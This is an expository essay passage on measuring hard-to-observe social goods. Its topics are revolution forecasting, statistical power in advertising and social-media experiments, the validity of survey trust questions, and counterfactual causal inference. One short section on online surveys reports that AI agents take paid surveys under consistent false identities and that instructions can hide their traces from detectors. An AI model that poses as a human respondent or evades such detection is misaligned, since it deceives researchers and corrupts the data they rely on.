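Kuran's best evidence comes from Iran, where even people with strong reasons to forecast correctly did not foresee how soon the Shah would fall. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

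Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people had concealed their opposition so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. Later models support parts of the argument. *A Shy Voter Model* (Kim, Park and Kahng, 2026) simulated voters who could hide their opinions. The balance of opinion shifted gradually when a small share of voters did so, and abruptly when a large share did. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* reproduced Kuran's pattern of rare but sweeping cascades, and found that these cascades depend on how much citizens know about the state of the whole system.

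Researchers did conduct some surveys in the Eastern bloc. Kuran cites a 1983 article on how people in five of its countries would have voted if they could, and tables from a youth research institute in Leipzig. The Czechoslovak government also had an official bulletin on public opinion, which carried a reminder to pollsters that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". The government could therefore know more about the extent of discontent than discontented citizens did. Publishing the figures might have shown people that many of their neighbors agreed with them, which could have helped start the uprising that the surveys were meant to predict.

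A trustworthy anonymous survey could have counted the people who wanted change, and so shown that a government was weaker than it looked. It would have had much more trouble measuring thresholds, because people may not know how large a demonstration would have to be before they joined it, especially if they have never seen one.

West Germans could answer pollsters freely, but most did not foresee reunification. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 23 percent of them in 1989 thought that the division of Germany would definitely or probably end in the foreseeable future. By then reforms had begun in the Soviet Union and Poland, and the share had risen from 7 percent in 1983. The poll registered a change of mood, but 44 percent were unsure, and "the foreseeable future" could mean decades.

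Surveys taken after the event can mislead in a different way, because people who know how something ended often remember having expected it. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes from surveys conducted in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime, which would help to explain why they took the risk. But they answered after they had won, so they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

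Much of the difficulty of predicting a revolution is practical, because no real survey comes close to measuring everyone's private opinions and thresholds. An observer who knew these could work out how close a country was to revolution, but not the date, which might depend on an accident that hadn't happened yet. Kuran predicts that revolutions will inevitably keep surprising the world. That is plausible for their timing, but a government's weakness is less likely to come as a surprise if its citizens can safely answer questions.

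### Neural networks and the lack of social tests

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on simulated systems approaching tipping points. The network could detect patterns that variance and correlation miss. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) presents a detector for another warning sign, flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one.

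Researchers have also made progress in predicting collapses that slowing down doesn't reveal. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used simulations of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, and its neural networks could predict collapses caused by a mix of gradual pressure, rapid change and random shocks. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) also describes deep learning as promising where conditions change quickly.

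These results may not carry over to social goods, because a detector of changes in oceans or lakes is not trained on anything like a parliament losing its authority. Finance offers one of the few tests on social data, because its records are long and frequent. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites a 2016 test by Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues, who found no critical slowing down before financial meltdowns but thought rising variability could still signal risk.

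No one seems to have run a test like the one on beehives for revolutions. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) points out that Kuran's model has the same mathematics as a simple tipping point, so slowing down should be possible in principle. Researchers would look for it in the share of people who openly support the opposition. Under a repressive government, that share may stay near zero until the final weeks, and the private preferences that drive it are hard to observe. Researchers could instead train a detector on simulated revolutions, but they would have few real ones with good enough records to check it against.

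## Diffuseness: effects spread thinly over many people

A diffuse effect can go unnoticed even when its total is large, because each person's share is small. Suppose a redesigned tax form takes each of 30 million people two minutes longer to fill in. Few will notice, but together they lose a million hours, about as much as 500 people work in a year.

If a tax form took two minutes longer to fill in but only thirty people used it, they would lose one hour between them, and the tax office could reasonably ignore it. With 30 million users, the loss would be a million hours, so the office needs to know whether the form really takes two minutes longer. That is hard to find out, because some people finish in twenty minutes and others take all weekend.

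### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For an experiment with two equal groups, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rule that is easy to remember:

*n* = 16*s*² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *d* is the difference to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average. If *d* is measured in standard deviations, *n* is 16 divided by *d*².

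The 16 comes from two conventions. The typical chance error in the difference between the two groups' averages, called the standard error, is √(2*s*²/*n*). Researchers usually count an effect as detected if their estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero, and they usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For that, the true effect must be about 0.84 standard errors beyond the two-standard-error threshold. Setting *d* = 2.84 × √(2*s*²/*n*) and solving for *n* gives roughly 16*s*²/*d*².

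Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters. If a childhood diet made men taller by 0.2 standard deviations, or 1.4 centimeters, researchers would need 400 men in each group to detect it. They would need 40,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, or 1.4 millimeters, and 4 million to detect an effect of 0.002, which is a little more than the thickness of a sheet of paper. At $25 per participant, the study would cost $20,000 for the largest effect and $200 million for the smallest.

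The size of a population limits how many people an experiment can include, and so how small an effect it can detect. If researchers split the whole US population into two groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.0003 standard deviations. In a country of 400,000 people, the limit would be about 0.009.

### Why advertisers can't tell profit from loss

The return on online advertising is hard to measure precisely, even when companies choose at random who sees an advertisement and then look up what those people bought. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 such experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company might learn, for example,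 that its return was between a loss of 40 percent and a gain of 60 percent.

An earlier draft, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. The average person spends $7 at the store during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If the store keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to earn a 25 percent return.

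An increase of 35 cents is only 0.0047 standard deviations, so detecting it takes about 730,000 people per group. That would show only that the advertisements had an effect. To learn whether they were worth the money, the store has to detect the 7-cent difference between breaking even and a good return. Since 7 cents is a fifth of 35, this takes 25 times as many people, or more than 18 million per group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10 percent return.

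Collecting data for longer often makes the estimate worse. Lewis and Rao show that another week of sales data adds more noise than information if that week's effect is less than half the average effect of the previous weeks. A small effect that fades slowly can therefore be harder to detect over a year than over two weeks.

Measuring the effect without an experiment is even less reliable, because companies aim advertisements at people who are already likely to buy. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells data to advertisers, called it straightforward to compare the purchases of people who had seen an advertisement with those of people who had not. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If the viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than the non-viewers, that difference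 would be 600 times the effect needed to break even.

Lewis and Rao's results may not apply to small firms or new products, and a large company that kept running expensive experiments could learn its average return. But advertisers have advantages that most public bodies lack. A city running a poster campaign to make neighbors slightly more considerate faces similar noise and has no sales records to consult.

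### The Facebook emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook detected a very small effect spread over many people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed what 689,003 users saw for a week. It hid some of their friends' posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another, and it hid posts at random from two control groups. Software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

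When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words that users wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. Detecting an effect this small, 0.02 standard deviations, takes 40,000 people per group. Each group had about 155,000. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Kramer and colleagues report this second effect as 0.001 standard deviations, which would take 16 million people per group to detect, but their significance test implies about 0.01. They argue that even an effect of 0.001 would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

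The experiment was easy to run because Facebook already stored every post, but the company had no record of how users felt, slept or treated their families that week. Someone who writes one fewer happy word in a thousand may be sadder, or may just be matching the tone of the posts they read. Kramer and colleagues doubt that mimicry explains everything, since hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But a larger sample could not settle the question, because it would add posts without recording anyone's mood.

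The participants didn't know they were in an experiment. Verma wrote in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out, although as a private company it didn't have to follow the federal rules on research.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Measuring people's moods rather than their words requires asking them, which costs more. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. All participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

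Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. On average, these effects are like 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result was significant on its own but not after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the 61 outcomes they tested. By Lehr's rule, detecting an effect of 0.041 takes about 9,500 people per group, and the six-week group had fewer than 4,000 Instagram users who finished the study. Adjusting for people's earlier moods lowers the number needed, but the study was still rather small for an effect of that size.

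Low power also exaggerates the effects researchers find. In a 2022 experiment with 140 people, a week without social media improved emotional state by 0.47 standard deviations. With 70 people in each group, a simple comparison is significant only if the estimated effect is at least 0.33, so a small true effect either goes undetected or looks several times too large. Across seven earlier experiments, Allcott and colleagues calculate a weighted average effect of 0.11, nearly twice their own estimate for Facebook.

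An effect of 0.06 is small compared with the average of 0.27 for psychological treatments. But if it held for 100 million users, several million people would feel happy more often. It might not hold, because fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study. Allcott and colleagues also warn that the effect could differ if many people left at once.

### Spillovers and the social media trap

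A spillover occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Suppose a town pays a random half of the households on each street to stop using leaf blowers on Sunday mornings. Noise carries, so everyone on the street sleeps better by the same amount. A researcher who compares the paid households with their neighbors will find no difference in sleep, however many streets the study includes.

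Spillovers can reverse the answer for social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw an offer at random and give it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it.

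| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student quits | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The researchers also ask other participants to quit | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants on campus quit together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first and last rows show how much worse off a student is when left out. Let *u* be the value of using TikTok, and *v* the value of not using it while everyone else does, both compared with a campus where nobody uses it. A student who quits alone goes from *u* to *v* and wants $55 in compensation, so *u* − *v* = 55. If everyone quits, the student goes from *u* to 0 and would pay $24 for that, so *u* = −24 and *v* = −79. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off, and would be $79 worse off as the only one not using it. An economist who looked only at individual demand would conclude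 that TikTok was worth $55 to each user.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay something for the joint shutdown, as would 83 percent of the students who didn't use TikTok. The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished gone was fear of missing out. By contrast, students wanted everyone to keep navigation apps, which few people feel left out for not using.

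These prices are rough. Bursztyn and colleagues note that only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part, and that students gave the Instagram shutdown about a 45 percent chance. Those who thought a shutdown more likely valued the platforms even less. When asked directly, however, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may have wanted a month off TikTok along with their friends, rather than a permanent end to it.

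The sign of the effect still matters more than its exact size. Allcott and colleagues measured what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay, which differs from the effect of the platform's existence. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that even what people do instead depends on how many others leave. Researchers could capture the spillovers within each campus by randomly assigning whole campuses instead of students, but each campus would then count as one observation, however many students it had.

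### What AI can and can't add

The Facebook software classed a post as positive if it contained even one positive word, so "not happy at all" could count as positive. A language model can judge whole sentences in millions of posts at little cost. That improves construct validity but adds less statistical power than one might expect. Lewis and Rao calculate that explaining half of the variation in an outcome is only as useful as doubling the sample. To cut the required sample from 4 million people per group to 40,000, an AI system would have to explain 99 percent of the variation. Most of the variation in people's moods and purchases comes from their lives, not from bad measurement, and much of it is unpredictable.

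AI systems can also reuse old experiments. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to train a model that predicts the effects of other campaigns. The model explained 88 percent of the variation in extra sales and other customer actions per dollar, compared with 19 percent for the industry's usual method, which credits a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked. This could save companies a great deal of testing, but it requires a large set of past experiments, and few social goods have even twenty.

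Missing records are a harder obstacle. *Close Enough?* (2022) tries to estimate advertising effects by deep learning without an experiment, and explains that the choice of who sees an advertisement depends on auction data that platforms typically don't keep. When companies keep good records, outsiders need their permission to use them. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* points out that experiments on this scale require close collaboration with private companies, which may have other goals. If a government ordered people's moods and conversations to be recorded, many citizens would consider that a greater harm than the one under study, and people might talk differently because they knew they were being recorded.

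Thinly spread harms become more serious when a company optimizes for something it records, such as time spent on its app. Suppose it makes a hundred changes that each keep people scrolling a little longer and lower their wellbeing by 0.002 standard deviations. A survey of 40,000 people per group would almost certainly miss each harm, but if the harms add up, the total is 0.2 standard deviations. The company could detect that with only 400 people per group by keeping some users on the old version and comparing them with users who received all hundred changes.

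That works only if the changes don't affect people who keep the old version. If the changes make public debate angrier or strangers less willing to trust one another, those people are affected too. Comparing whole countries would avoid this problem, but there are only about 200. Even if researchers could randomly assign 100 to each group, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

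## Social trust and what survey answers capture

Researchers compare countries on generalized trust, which is how much people trust strangers, such as the seller of a secondhand bicycle who wants payment before posting it. Particularized trust is trust in people one knows, such as relatives, friends and colleagues.

Generalized trust is a diffuse good because it saves many people a little trouble at a time. A landlord asks for a smaller deposit, two firms sign a shorter contract, and a student leaves a laptop on a library table while fetching coffee. Nobody records these savings, and some of the benefit goes to the tenant rather than the landlord who trusts them.

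There are no records of social trust to add up, so researchers ask people about it. The standard question asks people to choose between two answers, that "most people can be trusted" and that one can't be too careful with others. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann formulated it in 1948, according to Lin and Gelfand's *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, has included it since 1981. More than 500 research papers have used it, according to *Trauma and Trust*, a study of refugees.

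### Who "most people" are

The survey question about trusting "most people" is supposed to be about strangers, but many people think of someone they know when they answer it. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked half of a British sample about "most people" and the other half about people in their local area. Everyone then described who had come to mind. Of those asked about "most people", 42 percent thought of people they knew and 22 percent thought of people they didn't. Respondents who thought of people they knew reported much more trust.

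Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, asked 1,500 Americans online three versions of the trust question. They sorted 1,000 of the respondents' written descriptions by hand and trained an early language model to sort the rest, with 87 percent accuracy.

| Whom the question asks about | Share who thought of someone they knew | How much higher those people scored, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
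|---|---|---|
| Most people | 31% | 0.064 |
| People you meet for the first time | 30% | 0.037 |
| A total stranger you meet for the first time | 13% | 0.023 |

If 31 percent of people score 0.064 too high, the average is too high by only about 0.02. Even that may be an overestimate, since trusting people may be more likely to think of their friends. The error matters more when comparing groups whose members picture different people.

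When surveys ask about trust in "most people", the circle of people that respondents imagine differs between countries. The World Values Survey also asks how much people trust their family, their neighbors, people they meet for the first time and people of another nationality. The more closely answers about "most people" follow trust in strangers and foreigners rather than trust in family and neighbors, the wider the imagined circle. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) used this comparison in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* to estimate the width of the circle in 51 countries. In 41 of them, "most people" meant mainly people outside the respondent's own groups. But the circle was much narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and some countries moved a long way in the trust ranking after the researchers adjusted for its width.

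Lin and Gelfand argue that the standard measures favor Western countries. In some societies people rely on close, lasting commitments instead of the goodwill of strangers, and surveys record them as distrustful. Their evidence is that trust scores are higher in countries that are culturally closer to the United States. The same pattern would appear if Westerners really did trust strangers more, so it doesn't prove that the measures are biased. Still, a low score doesn't mean that people lack every kind of trust.

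### Wording, scales and caution

Survey institutes also disagree about how to ask about trust. Some have replaced the two standard answers with a scale from 0 to 10, and some leave out the warning about being careful and ask only whether it is possible to trust people. Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2015), in *Measuring Generalized Trust*, ran two experiments, with 12,009 volunteers and a random sample of 2,947 people, to test how these choices change the answers.

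Bodor, Hegedüs and Grünhut (2025), in *Content Validity of Conventional Questionnaire-based Measurement of Trust*, asked 550 Hungarian students twice in a row whether most people can be trusted, first with a 0-to-10 scale and then with the two standard answers. Of the students who said that one can't be too careful, 57 percent had just given a score of 6 or more, which indicates trust, compared with only 49 percent of those who said that most people can be trusted. The two answers were practically unrelated, which is hard to believe when the students gave them moments apart. A recording error might explain this, especially since the 0-to-10 scores did rise with trust in people the students were meeting for the first time.

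A person can agree with both standard answers, that "most people can be trusted" and that you "cannot be too careful". Someone who believes that 95 people in 100 are honest may still be very careful, because one of the other five could empty their bank account. *Trauma and Trust* therefore offered "cannot be too careful" and "most people cannot be trusted" as separate answers, but its main analysis counted both as low trust.

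### Trust games and lost wallets

People risk no money when they answer a survey about trust, so economists compare the answers with decisions about real money. In a trust game, one player might receive $10 and send any part of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. A player who sends all $10 ends up with $15 if the partner splits the $30 evenly, and with nothing if the partner keeps it all.

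*Measures of Interpersonal Trust* (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), a working paper for the OECD, compared survey answers with the amounts that 2,375 people in seven countries sent. The correlation was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one measure accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the other.

Some of the weakness is due to noise. When people in Spain and Colombia answered the trust question again after seven months, their answers correlated at only about 0.44. Uslaner reports in *The Generalized Trust Questions in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study* that at least three-quarters of Americans give the same answer over periods as long as four years. This doesn't necessarily mean the American answers are more stable, because people who answered by tossing a coin would give the same answer half the time.

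Noise in a measure lowers its correlations with other measures, multiplying them by the square root of its reliability. The survey answers have a reliability of 0.44, so correcting for their noise raises the correlation from 0.11 to 0.11/√0.44, or about 0.17. The game is about as noisy as the survey question, and correcting for that too gives roughly 0.25, which is still low.

In Spain, Carlin and colleagues also told people whom they were dealing with, such as a Catalan or a supporter of a particular party, in both the survey and the game. The correlation between the two rose from 0.05 to 0.40, so vague wording is evidently part of the problem. But a dislike of Catalans would affect both the survey answer and behavior in the game, so some of the increase may come from prejudice instead of a better measure of generalized trust.

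*Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, reports a test of honesty outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices, theaters and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with an email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

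Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. Americans predicting the US results expected money to make people less honest, and a group of leading economists also failed to predict the increase. Across countries, the share of wallets reported ranged from 14 to 76 percent.

People may know roughly how honest their country is, even if they can't predict how money affects honesty. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2025) found that the standard trust question predicted wallet returns well. In the 30 countries where they could correct for measurement error, the correlation was 0.58 before the correction and 0.69 after it. Asking people directly whether a stranger would return a lost item predicted returns only slightly better. An alternative trust question, on whether people "have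 only the best intentions", hardly predicted wallet returns, even though its designers had chosen it because it predicts behavior in trust games.

This is the best evidence that the standard question measures something real, but wallet returns measure the honesty of clerks in large cities rather than trust. Wealth or good government might also raise both honesty and trust. The question also misses part of what wallet returns measure. Trust answers alone accounted for 43 percent of the variation in income per person across countries (on a logarithmic scale), and adding wallet returns raised this to 63 percent.

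The wallet experiment can't show whether trust is rising or falling, because researchers ran it only once, between 2013 and 2016. *Who are Your Joneses?* recounts that the political scientist Robert Putnam once complained that he could find no behavioral measure of trends in trust. Researchers still depend largely on the survey question to track those trends.

### Why the question works better for countries than for individuals

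Averaging many answers removes most of the noise. Suppose surveys of 1,000 people per country find that 60 percent in one country and 20 percent in another say most people can be trusted. Any one answer may depend on whether a taxi driver overcharged the respondent that morning, but the typical chance error in the higher figure is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and the error in the lower one is smaller. Both errors are far too small to explain the 40-point gap.

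Another reason, according to Carlin and colleagues, is that trust is partly an estimate of how strangers behave, and people in the same country are judging much the same strangers. Differences between their answers therefore come largely from personality. People in different countries are judging different strangers, so national averages can reflect real differences in how strangers behave. Across 36 national averages, Carlin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the survey question and the trust game, but with so few countries this could be due to chance.

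Averaging removes only the errors that vary from person to person. If everyone in a country takes "most people" to mean their neighbors, a larger sample just gives a more precise figure for trust in neighbors.

National averages are also too coarse for judging most policies. If about 40 percent of people trust strangers and a survey questions a new sample of 1,500 each year, Lehr's rule implies that it can reliably detect year-to-year changes only if they are about 5 percentage points or larger. Detecting a 1-point change would take more than 38,000 people a year, and the survey still wouldn't show the cause.

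### AI interviewers

The easiest way to find out whom people have in mind is to ask them, and language models make asking cheaper. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI system that gave a 123-question survey to members of a randomly recruited American panel. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) concluded that such interviewers already outperform older automated phone systems but mishear some answers and ask follow-up questions of uneven quality.

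In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or a small AI model. Students interviewed by the AI were asked more than twice as many questions and wrote about 65 percent more text. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

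For *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Wuttke, Lang and colleagues had an AI system interview Germans about migration. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar average scores on an 11-point immigration scale, but social cohesion made up 19 percent of what SPD supporters said about migration and 9 percent of what FDP supporters said. An AI interviewer could similarly distinguish between two people who both say that most people can be trusted, when one is thinking of her colleagues and the other of passengers on a night bus.

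The analysis included only 571 of the 1,039 people in that study. Some dropped out, and the researchers couldn't match about a quarter of the interviews to survey answers. Many of those who finished said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. Dropouts would be a particular problem in a study of trust, because people willing to confide in a machine may be more trusting than those who hang up.

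### Simulated respondents

Some researchers want to replace survey respondents altogether with language models. In silicon sampling, a model answers survey questions as if it were a person of a given age, occupation and country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared the answers of two small models with those of real people in the European Social Survey, across 30 countries and 42 questions, including whether most people can be trusted.

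Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real answers of the people being simulated. The typical correlation was below 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical prediction from five facts about each person. The better model's answers also varied only about 60 percent as much as the real ones.

That model did better at ranking countries, but nearly all of its success came from being given the country's name. When Wang gave it only a person's gender, age and birth year, its national averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country raised this to 0.52. Averaging neighboring countries' real survey results ranked countries about as well as the model did and came much closer to the actual levels.

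Real people's answers also work better for countries than for individuals, but they depend on what people in the country have experienced. A model given only a country's name may instead be repeating old surveys or stereotypes, and it could easily miss a fall in trust that began last month. Larger models may do better. Wang also cites research in which models given real people's interviews or survey answers reproduced those people's other answers fairly well, but this approach still requires questioning people first.

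### Automated answers in online surveys

AI agents can also take surveys meant for humans, and online panels give people a reason to use them by paying for each completed survey. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports that agents can complete whole studies while maintaining a consistent false identity. Estimates of how often this happens are still low on most platforms, but cheaper agents could make it more common.

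Suppose 40 percent of real respondents say that most people can be trusted, and 5 percent of all answers come from agents that always choose that option. The survey would show 0.95 × 40 + 5 = 43 percent, which would look like a modest recovery in trust.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for detecting AI-written text did little better than chance at detecting agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several traces of the agents' behavior worked better, though targeted instructions could hide individual traces. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), however, agents often said they were AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, though someone who wants the payment could tell an agent to lie.

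Answers written by language models threaten the method that researchers use to check the trust question. Landesvatter and Bauer recruited people online and asked them to describe who had come to mind when they answered it, and a language model can now invent such a description in seconds. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing students on campus. A national survey can send interviewers to people's homes, but that costs far more.

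### What a better question could not settle

Most of these difficulties are practical, arising because researchers have to use surveys to learn what people expect of strangers. Researchers can reduce them by asking about "a total stranger" instead of "most people", separating caution from distrust, and paying for larger samples and in-person interviews.

That observer would still have to decide which kinds of trust count. *Measuring Generalized Trust* (Robbins, 2022) presents questionnaires that cover four of them. In one, respondents say whether they would trust a stranger to keep a damaging secret, repay a loan of $1,000, give advice about money or look after a loved one. If people in one town would lend to a stranger but not leave a child with one, and people in another town would do the reverse, ranking the towns requires weighting the two kinds of trust, as with the abilities on Michell's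 scale of independence. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the four answers separately, but a government that wants a single trust score as a target has to choose them.

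## Counterfactuality: benefits defined by what would otherwise have happened

The benefit of an action is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had someone acted differently. People can observe only what happened. A town could measure trust perfectly and still not know whether its new community center had raised it, because trust might have risen or fallen without the center.

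### Potential outcomes

Suppose a clinic offers an exercise course to people with back pain. Statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the patient's outcome with the course and *Y*(0) is the outcome without it, where 1 means recovery and 0 means continued pain. The effect of the course on that patient is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0),

which is 1 if the course helps, −1 if it harms and 0 if it makes no difference.

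| Patient | Took the course? | *Y*(1) | *Y*(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 1 | ? | 0 or 1 |
| Ben | yes | 0 | ? | 0 or −1 |
| Carla | no | ? | 1 | 0 or −1 |
| David | no | ? | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Ana recovered and may credit the course, but back pain often goes away by itself. Waiting eventually solves the problem of delay, but it will never replace a question mark in this table with an outcome. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit (the person, class or country that receives the treatment), so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

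What would otherwise have happened is sometimes poorly defined as well as unobservable. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, consider the statement that a woman got a good job because she went to college. Without college she might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and the effect of college depends on which of these she would have done. Similarly, the benefit of a country's parliament depends on whether the alternative is a king, a junta or a different parliament.

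### Two ways around the problem

Holland describes a "scientific solution" of assuming that cases are alike. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They are also assuming that the room's response doesn't depend on when they try the switch, and that leaving it alone earlier didn't change how the light responds now. Another version compares two units and assumes that they respond identically, as when an engineer loads one of two matching bolts until it breaks.

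These assumptions work well for bolts but badly for people. A fourth grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic program can't then take the standard one as if that year had never happened. Imbens and Rubin count the same person at two different times as two different units.

The "statistical solution" estimates the average effect instead of individual effects. The average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) equals the average of *Y*(1) minus the average of *Y*(0), so researchers can estimate the two averages from different groups of people, provided the groups are comparable. Suppose the patients who sign up for the exercise course are fitter, so that 65 percent of them would have recovered without it, compared with 50 percent of the others. If the course adds 10 percentage points, the recovery rates will be 75 and 50 percent. The course accounts for only 10 points of that 25-point difference.

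Random assignment removes the other 15 points, apart from chance differences. The comparison still depends on every treated patient getting the same treatment and on one patient's treatment not affecting another's outcome.

### What an average hides

Suppose the clinic runs a flawless randomized trial with millions of patients, and 60 percent recover with the course and 50 percent without it. The course may have helped 10 percent of patients and harmed none, or it may have helped 50 percent and harmed 40 percent. The trial would produce the same data in either case.

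To see why, divide every 100 patients into four groups. Let *b* be the number who recover either way, *h* the number who recover only with the course (helped), *k* the number who recover only without it (harmed), and *n* the number who recover in neither case. The trial reveals that

*h* + *b* = 60 and *k* + *b* = 50.

The four groups add up to 100, so *h* = 60 − *b*, *k* = 50 − *b* and *n* = *b* − 10. None of these can be negative, so *b* lies between 10 and 50.

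| | Recover either way | Helped | Harmed | Recover in neither case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most harm | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

If a share *p*₁ recovers with a treatment and *p*₀ without it, the share harmed is at least *p*₀ − *p*₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) traces these bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people often wrongly think a randomized trial reveals the probability that a treatment benefits someone.

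Knowing more about each patient can narrow the range, though studying more patients would not. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to calculate the bounds separately for people with different characteristics and then average them. Suppose half the patients are under 50, and 90 percent of these recover with the course and 60 percent without it. Among the older half, 30 percent recover with it and 40 percent without it. The overall rates are still 60 and 50 percent. But the clinic can now calculate that the course harms at most 10 percent of the younger patients and between 10 and 40 percent of the older ones. Averaged across the two groups, it harms between 5 and 25 percent of all patients, even though it raises the overall recovery rate.

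Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, everyone would have the same outcome in at least one of the two conditions. Records about people are rarely complete enough for that.

Whether the hidden harm matters depends on the decision. In Holland's example, a state education director choosing one reading program for all first graders needs only the average effect. A parent choosing for one child may find that average irrelevant. Statisticians also disagree about what counts as harm. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) distinguishes harm to a group, where more people are expected to die with the treatment than without it, from harm to individuals who would die with the treatment but live without it. If the clinic offers its course only to patients under 50, it avoids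 the first kind of harm as far as its data can show, but it may still be harming up to a tenth of those patients.

### Countries and other single cases

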